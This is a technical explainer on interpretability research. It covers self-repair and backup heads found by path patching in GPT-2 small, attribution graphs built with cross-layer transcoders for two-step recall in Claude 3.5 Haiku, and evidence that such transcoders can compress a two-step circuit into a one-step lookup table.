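Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which later heads used it, so they developed path patching, which changes only chosen paths. To test whether an inhibition head affects the name movers' queries, for example, they:

1. ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and recorded all the activations;
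2. ran it on the original again, with the inhibition head's output from the altered sentence and every other head held at its original output, and recorded the name movers' new queries;
3. ran it on the original once more, inserted only those queries and let everything after them respond.

If the gap between the two names falls a lot, this connection matters. The MLPs recompute their outputs in the second step, so a "direct" connection here is one that bypasses other heads but may go through MLPs.

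The researchers worked backwards from the output. They found three heads with large positive direct effects on the answer and called them name movers. They then looked for the heads that affected the name movers' queries, and continued tracing effects back towards the input in this way.

### When the model works without its main heads

GPT-2 small still favored the right name after Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that had seemed to supply it. The gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. When they repeated the path-patching test, they found that other heads now supplied the name, and they labeled the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the originals, while the others are more varied, including one that mainly copies "John". Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the right name's score less than before,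 and the other began to raise it.

Researchers call this self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues confirmed it in the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three name movers reduced the gap by 0.28 from its normal 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Self-repair can make ablation understate a head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's score, and a later head makes up 1.5 when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so ablation measures only a quarter of the head's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines the amount of self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. In this example it is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

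The later head could make up the 1.5 in two ways. It could be a backup, which adds nothing while the first head is present and adds 1.5 when that head is removed. Or it could be a counterweight, which subtracts 1.5 in response to the first head's output and stops when that output disappears. The table compares the two, assuming that the rest of the network adds nothing in the backup case and 1.5 in the counterweight case.

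| Heads in place | Score with a backup | Score with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Only the later head | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the first head | 2 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing the first head gives the same result in both columns. The experimenter also has to remove only the later head to tell the columns apart. This changes nothing if the later head is a backup and raises the score if it is a counterweight.

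### What causes self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 prompts about facts. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the most likely token, lowered it less after a removal. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention produced most of the response when they removed earlier layers, and MLPs produced almost all of it when they removed layer 23.

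Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't required. It could still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by removing single heads from models of several families. They found it for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model gave the right token a higher score without the head than with it.

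One cause is the final normalisation, through which entropy neurons also work. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token's score is 20, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes normalisation enlarge the rest by 2%. The new score is 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89, so it falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5. As with entropy neurons, this enlargement doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so it recovers no information about which one is right. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure too imprecise to show anything beyond the mechanism's existence.

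A second cause is that a small number of MLP neurons compensate for the removed component. In one test on Llama 7B, the layer had 11,008 neurons, yet the one that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens tested. The compensating neurons may be the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the last layers of GPT-2.

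Backup heads need another explanation, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that several late heads can do the same job, but the first one to do it changes the stream so that the others don't repeat it. In support of this, they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. Backup heads also sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed.

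They call this idea speculative and point to evidence against it, such as previous-token and induction heads, which don't seem to have replacements. If these heads have none, the name circuit shows how neighbouring layers can have the same function while distant layers have different ones. Several heads in layers 9 to 11 can copy a name, but none of them does what the previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 do.

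### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is explained entirely by counterweights that are already active before any component is removed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers gradually changed these neurons' activations from the normal value to the value for the opposite answer, rather than just removing the neurons.

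As the original signal weakened, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly for 68 of the 81 later units tested, and 52 of these supported the right answer more. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also changed linearly, and all seven supported the right answer more as the signal weakened. A backup that switches on only after a serious loss should instead respond little at first and then sharply.

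These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't rule out backups. A head whose contribution rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 as another head weakens would also produce a straight line, even if it opposes nothing in the intact model. The negative name movers clearly oppose the right answer in the intact model. The documented backup heads are different, and ranking GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one alone hardly separates them from the rest. GPT-2 small therefore probably has both opposing heads and backups.

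*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports both responses in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the text, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying had less and less effect. When the experimenters blocked only the direct connections from the removed heads, the suppressing heads responded but the backup heads did not, so the backup heads must rely on a less direct signal.

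Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The earlier 30% is a share of a different quantity on a different task, so the two figures don't conflict.

### Why gradients miss backup heads

Path patching requires extra runs for every connection, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that estimates the effect of patching every component at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when an activation $a$ changes very slightly:

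$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{original}})\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial a}$$

The estimate is exact if the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new value, but self-repair changes that rate. Let $a$ be 1 when the first head is working normally and 0 when it is gone, and suppose a backup adds just enough to keep the score from falling below 1.5. The score is then $\max(2a, 1.5)$. At $a = 1$ its rate of change is 2, so attribution patching predicts that removing the head will lower the score by 2, but the score only falls by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5. The estimate happens to equal the head's direct effect in this example.

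Integrated gradients, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as a way of reducing such problems, averages the gradient over the range between a baseline and the actual value. In the example, the gradient is 2 as $a$ falls from 1 to 0.75, and the gradient is 0 below that, so the average is 0.5, which is correct. But the backup scores zero under both methods, because its output is zero both in the intact model and after its removal, which leaves no difference to multiply by the gradient.

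Gong and colleagues proved more generally that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. They also tested how well different methods find GPT-2 small's eight documented backups, by measuring how often each method ranks a random backup above a random other head. Attribution patching scored 0.65 and a version of integrated gradients scored 0.58, where chance is 0.5.

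Their own method removes the name movers first and then measures how much more important each remaining head becomes. It scored 0.94. The score dropped to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The result therefore depends on removing the right heads, so the experimenter has to know part of the circuit before looking for its backups.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

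Restoring a component instead of removing it can also mislead researchers. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT models recall facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the subject's name and restored one activation at a time, as Liu and colleagues later did with Pythia 12B. Restoring the output of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name was especially effective at recovering the correct answer. They could also change a fact by editing the weights of one such MLP, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores that fact.

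A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well editing that layer works. They found that it hardly does, and that edits could succeed in layers the tracing method had not picked out. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact.

The usual reply is that tracing shows which activations carry the information when the model recalls a fact, while editing shows where a change in the weights can produce a different answer. An edit can add new information that overrides the old fact, wherever that fact is stored. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, for example, reversing the signals from the inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 makes "John" the more likely name, although heads in later layers copy the name to the output.

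## Tracing a two-step answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Recalling where the Space Needle is takes one fact, but some questions take two, and a model that answers straight away has to combine them before writing its first token. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it could have learned from its training text to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin", and answered without identifying the state.

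Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that it does both. They traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, and this shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

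Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

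They also replaced Texas with California. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar replacements worked for other places, though some that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that later parts of the model take a state from these features and look up its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer, "Austin", came through the Texas features and how much came through the shortcut, because a strong California signal could override both. Experiments that edit stored facts have the same weakness.

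### Why features replace neurons

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build such a graph. Its nodes could be neurons, but polysemantic neurons would make the graph hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder would provide clearer features, but it only breaks down the activations at one point in the network and doesn't describe how an MLP turns its input into its output.

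A transcoder does. It takes the same input as an MLP, and researchers train it to give the same output through a small number of active features. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ receives, the transcoder calculates feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and an estimate $\hat y^{\ell}$ of the MLP's output. Leaving out constant terms,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat y^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell}$$

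JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training penalises errors in the estimate. It also penalises feature activity, so that few features are active at once.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature still reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

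For example, the estimate for layer 3 is the sum of what features at layers 1, 2 and 3 write to that layer, and each pair of layers has its own matrix. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the graph when several layers repeat the same work. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in an 18-layer research model, which completes it with "Denmark". With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1.

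Ameisen and colleagues suggest why a model might need such repetition. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so anything an early layer wrote becomes a shrinking share of it. Some neighbouring layers may therefore do much the same work, writing the same information again to keep it usable.

The shorter, cross-layer graph also loses detail. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other, but the cross-layer graph left this out. A cross-layer transcoder can even learn to skip a step that the model takes.

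### What the researchers hold fixed

Putting the transcoder in place of every MLP gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases tested. (The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or was very sure of.) To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement so that it matches the original exactly. They:

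- add back, at each layer and token position, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate;
- fix every attention weight at its value in the original run;
- fix the number by which each normalisation step divides the stream.

The only nonlinearity left is the threshold of each feature. Before the threshold applies, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and the corrections. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, its weight is

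$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ the vector it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ adds up all the routes from the source's position to the target's through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. It is a Jacobian, like the matrix in the Jacobian lens, but is for a single prompt instead of an average over many, and excludes routes through other MLPs.

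### One edge in numbers

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a Texas feature at the word "Dallas" has an activation of 2. The feature writes (0.5, 0) to layer 1 and (0.3, 0.2) to layer 2. At the last word of the prompt, a "say Austin" feature in layer 4 reads the direction (1, 2). The only route between the two features is a head in layer 3, which copies the stream from "Dallas" to the last word with an attention weight of 0.5.

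The two vectors that the Texas feature writes add up to (0.8, 0.2), whose dot product with (1, 2) is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The attention weight reduces this to 0.6, and multiplying by the activation gives an edge weight of 1.2.

If the "say a capital" features contribute another 0.9 and the corrections 0.3, the total input is 2.4. With a threshold of 1.8, the "say Austin" feature is active at 2.4, and half of that comes from the Texas feature. Removing the Texas feature would leave 1.2, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to zero rather than by half. Removing the "say a capital" features instead would leave 1.5, which is also below the threshold. Edge weights measure how much each input contributed to an activation, which can differ from how much the activation would change if that input were removed.

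### Error nodes and pruning

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which contain whatever the MLPs computed that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

Error nodes sometimes hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a password-stealing program, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features.

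Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs of the weights and divide the edges into each node by their total. In the example above, the weights 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 become shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths. Suppose the "say Austin" feature provides 60% of the input to the score for "Austin", and the Texas feature provides another 10% directly. The Texas feature's influence on the answer is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

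The standard settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, so one box labelled "Texas" represents many features. They chose the groups and labels before running the tests on the model, so the results couldn't influence the grouping.

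### How closely a graph matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each of three steps, only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence avoids them throughout.

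Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, published an open implementation of the method, which reaches higher scores on two smaller models:

| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, one prompt | One per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer research model, one prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer (CLT-Forge) | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

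The figures for the 18-layer model come from a single sentence about patent examiners, so the difference between the two implementations may be partly due to the prompts and models used. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems harder to imitate. Its largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with about 12% for the 18-layer model.

A graph can score well on both measures and still describe different steps from the ones the model takes. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the 18-layer model and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts. They also disturbed the model and its substitute in the same way. One layer later, the two responses were still similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over the following layers. The method is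 therefore least reliable for long chains of steps, which matter most for questions about depth.

The results of the interventions on the Dallas prompt also vary in how strong they are as evidence. While changing a feature, the researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effects of one feature on another have to agree with the graph, so the drop in the Texas features after suppressing Dallas may have been partly automatic. This setup did not guarantee that the answer would change to "Sacramento", and Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as the most important evidence.

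*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that its published examples are successes. The Dallas prompt shows that the model can answer in two steps, but not how often it does.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test of the method on a task that researchers already partly understood. The company trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had previously found neurons that compare possible end years with the start year. Goodfire found transcoder features that promote large numbers, but one of the most influential promoted much the same numbers whatever the start year, so it could favour 62 even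 when the start year ended in 90. Transcoder features may divide a computation differently from the neurons they replace.

### Why a head attends where it does

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information the heads copied but not why they copied it from a particular word. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model found the name that had followed "Aunt". In the Dallas example, too, the graph can't explain why a head would copy information from "Dallas" rather than from another word.

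Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. A head's attention score depends on a query and a key, which are both linear functions of the stream. If the stream is a sum of features $\sum_i a_i u_i$ at the query's position and $\sum_j b_j v_j$ at the key's, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

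$$q\cdot k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j$$

(Other terms cover constants and what the features don't capture.) Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, some of the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their keys. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as in GPT-2 small.

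Kamath and colleagues also used the method to trace how the model answers whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign of a two-step process in which the model recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

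To separate the contributions of individual heads in these extended graphs, Kamath and colleagues use features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoder features. Influence through the MLPs is then no longer linear, so an edge may be less informative about other prompts. The method also explains a position's attention score without automatically showing why competing positions scored lower.

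### Shared meanings between language-specific layers

In the graphs, the kind of feature changes with depth. Early features are often easiest to label by the words that activate them, and late features by the words they promote. Features in the middle are more abstract. Neurons show much the same pattern. The best evidence from transcoders comes from text in several languages, because researchers can use it to apply the same measurement to every layer.

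Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features in the first few layers track the language of the prompt. Other features, mostly shared across the languages, represent smallness and the request for an opposite. Together, these activate features for largeness, and later features select a word in the right language. Of the 27 features in groups labelled as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

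The researchers could change each part of the computation separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features in the middle layers with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Swapping the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

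To see whether this extends beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. At each layer, they divided the number of features active for both versions by the number active for at least one. Relative to pairs of unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle. However, the shared features often had stronger direct connections to output words in English than in other languages. Larger models may also share more features between languages, as Anthropic reports that the proportion shared in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model.

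English dominates the training data of most language models, so one might suspect that the shared middle is just English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%. For each feature, they calculated what share $p_l$ of its activity occurred in each language $l$, after which they scored how evenly it was spread:

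$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature active only in French scores 0, one active equally in two languages scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1. The average score, weighted by how often each feature is active, rose towards the middle layers and then fell in every mixture. A model trained with no English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't depend on English, though a model trained mostly on English may still favour it.

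The pattern was absent from their four-layer models, where all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that it emerges only above a minimum model size. The small models were also trained only on simple children's stories, so depth may not be the whole explanation. The boundary between language-specific and shared layers isn't strict. Features in the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning, but where the tokenizer broke Arabic words into fragments, the layers up to layer 3 reassembled them.

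When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the size of the sum along one path and finds its final digit along another. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features that represented the full answer until the very last layers, where the paths come together. In this example, the last layers do more than strengthen an existing answer, at least as the transcoder represents the computation.

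### Replacing a spider with an ant

Evidence for intermediate steps also comes from a method that doesn't use transcoders. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar replacement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word a direction in the residual stream. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

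On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate word produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the remaining cases, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the lens may have missed the direction the model was using.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". If so, exchanging it would replace the answer directly, and the result would not be evidence of a two-step process. The Texas features could likewise include part of "Austin". In Sonnet 4.5, at least, the earlier effect of exchanging the intermediate word is evidence against this explanation.

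The researchers also tested whether one intermediate representation works for several questions. They made the same swap, "France" for "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. According to Anthropic, the answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". A memorised link between one question and one answer couldn't produce all four. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and most failures occurred where the original word was barely present in the lens beforehand.

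### When the first step comes too late

If the second step uses the result of the first, a model that finishes the first step late may have too few layers left that can do the second. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late* with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They tested six Llama and Pythia models and compared questions the models answered correctly with questions they got wrong even though they answered each step correctly on its own.

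To find out when each name became available, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts the activation at one token into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. They looked for Lennon at the end of "*Imagine*" and for Ono at the last word of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which the right name first appeared, counting only the cases where it did appear.

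| Model (number of layers) | Lennon: right answers | Lennon: wrong answers | Ono: right answers | Ono: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

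The intermediate name came before the final one in every model, as expected if the steps run in sequence. The evidence that a late first step causes wrong answers is more mixed. The first step finished clearly later for wrong answers in Llama 3 8B, but the difference was small in most of the other models and reversed in two.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly by taking an activation from a later layer, putting it back into an earlier layer at the same position and running the model from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the questions the model had first answered wrong, depending on the model and the position. The result suggests that earlier layers can retrieve facts that later layers can't, or that the model needed more layers to finish.

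The scoring behind these percentages was lenient, because a question counted as fixed if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such combinations, and some could give the right answer by luck. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to improve answers, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. They expect letting the model write out its reasoning to work far better.

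Running out of layers is also unlikely to explain every failure. Patchscopes found the right final answer at the last word of the prompt for 33–65% of the questions the models got wrong. Either the models had already computed the answer but didn't output it, or they computed it only while processing the second prompt. In the second case, the layers in the table may be too early, because an inserted activation can pass through many more layers before the model outputs a name.

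Shortcuts are another complication. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", but a model could still have learned a direct link between the complete question and its answer. A later paper, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), studies this problem.

The second step also comes earlier than the title *Hopping Too Late* might suggest. When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, the final answer was available by layer 31 of 80 on average. Both steps therefore fit into the first half of the network, which is compatible with the lack of evidence that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does deeper computation on such questions.

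## A two-step logic circuit that the tracing tool reports as one step

Researchers can check an attribution graph against a known answer if they build the network themselves. They can't do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nobody knows exactly which steps it takes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues set every weight of a tiny network by hand so that it computes a logical formula in two steps. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network. The transcoder reproduced every output, but its features showed only one step.

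### The network and two inputs

The formula is (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \max(0,\,a-b-1) & f &= \max(0,\,b-a-1)\\
g &= \max(0,\,c-d-1) & h &= \max(0,\,d-c-1)
\end{aligned}$$

Neuron $e$ gives 1 only when a is true and b is false, and $f$ gives 1 only in the reverse case, so $e+f$ equals a XOR b. In the same way, $g+h$ equals c XOR d. The second layer has one neuron, which gives 1 only if both XORs are true:

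$$i = \max(0,\,e+f+g+h-1)$$

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 |

As in a transformer, both layers add their results to a residual stream, where each of the nine values has its own dimension. The second layer depends on the first layer's results. Erasing $e$ through $h$ from the stream before the second layer makes $i$ equal to max(0, −1) = 0 for every input.

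### A lookup table in the first layer

Lange and colleagues gave the transcoder 32 features per layer and trained it on all 16 possible inputs. The trained transcoder used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. The first-layer features could also write to the second layer's output.

Four of the eight neurons each respond to one of the four input combinations that make the formula true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final 1. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. Together, the eight neurons work as a lookup table that maps the inputs directly to the answer.

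A simplified entry in such a table could be $\max(0,\,a-b+c-d-3)$. It gives 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features would cover the other true cases.

An attribution graph made from this transcoder would have no edge from the XORs to the answer. Erasing $e$ to $h$ destroys the answer, which anyone relying on the graph would not expect. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one did read $e$ to $h$ and was active only when the formula was true.

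### Why training rewards the shortcut

The shortcut pays off because of the penalty on feature activity. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty for one feature is

$$\lambda\,\tanh\big(k\,\|W\|\,a\big)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $\lambda$ and $k$ are constants, and $W$ is a single long vector made by joining everything the feature writes to every layer. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the length of $W$ is √9 = 3. Nine separate features that each write to one layer have a combined length of 9. The tanh function also levels off, so one feature never costs more than $\lambda$, however much it writes. Some other versions limit only the number of active features, which makes writing to extra layers free.

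In the XOR network, the features for the true cases are already active in the first layer. If they also write the final answer, no additional feature needs to activate in the second layer.

Lookup tables grow quickly, which might prevent this error in larger models. A formula that joins ten XORs with AND needs only 20 first-layer neurons, but a lookup table would need an entry for each of the 1,024 input combinations that make it true. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible in realistic settings. However, the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist, so a transcoder with millions of features has room for many lookup entries.

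The researchers suggest penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers would incur about the same penalty as nine features. They hadn't tested this when they proposed it. Another researcher who tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Strengthening a feature or transforming it

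Cross-layer transcoders merge features because long chains of repeated features, such as the Copenhagen chain, make a graph hard to read. Merging is harmless when several layers add to the same feature and act like one large MLP, but it hides a step when one layer computes a feature and a later layer turns it into a different one.

Lange and colleagues propose telling the two apart by comparing the directions in which the layers write. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, the later layer isn't just strengthening the same feature. The XOR network passes this test for a two-step circuit because $e$ and $i$ have separate dimensions.

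This test can mislead in a real model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that a single feature's direction can drift from layer to layer. Two layers can also write in different directions without either using the other's result.

The researchers' causal test is more informative. It stops the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote and changes nothing else. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably contributing to one feature in parallel. If it fails, the later layer needed the intermediate result. The test doesn't settle every case, because if each layer in a chain reads the Copenhagen feature and strengthens it, blocking the connection would weaken the result even though no new feature appears. The two tests therefore work best together.

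### Signs of the same problem in GPT-2 and Gemma

Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of text and aiming for about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, all layers had similar numbers of active features.

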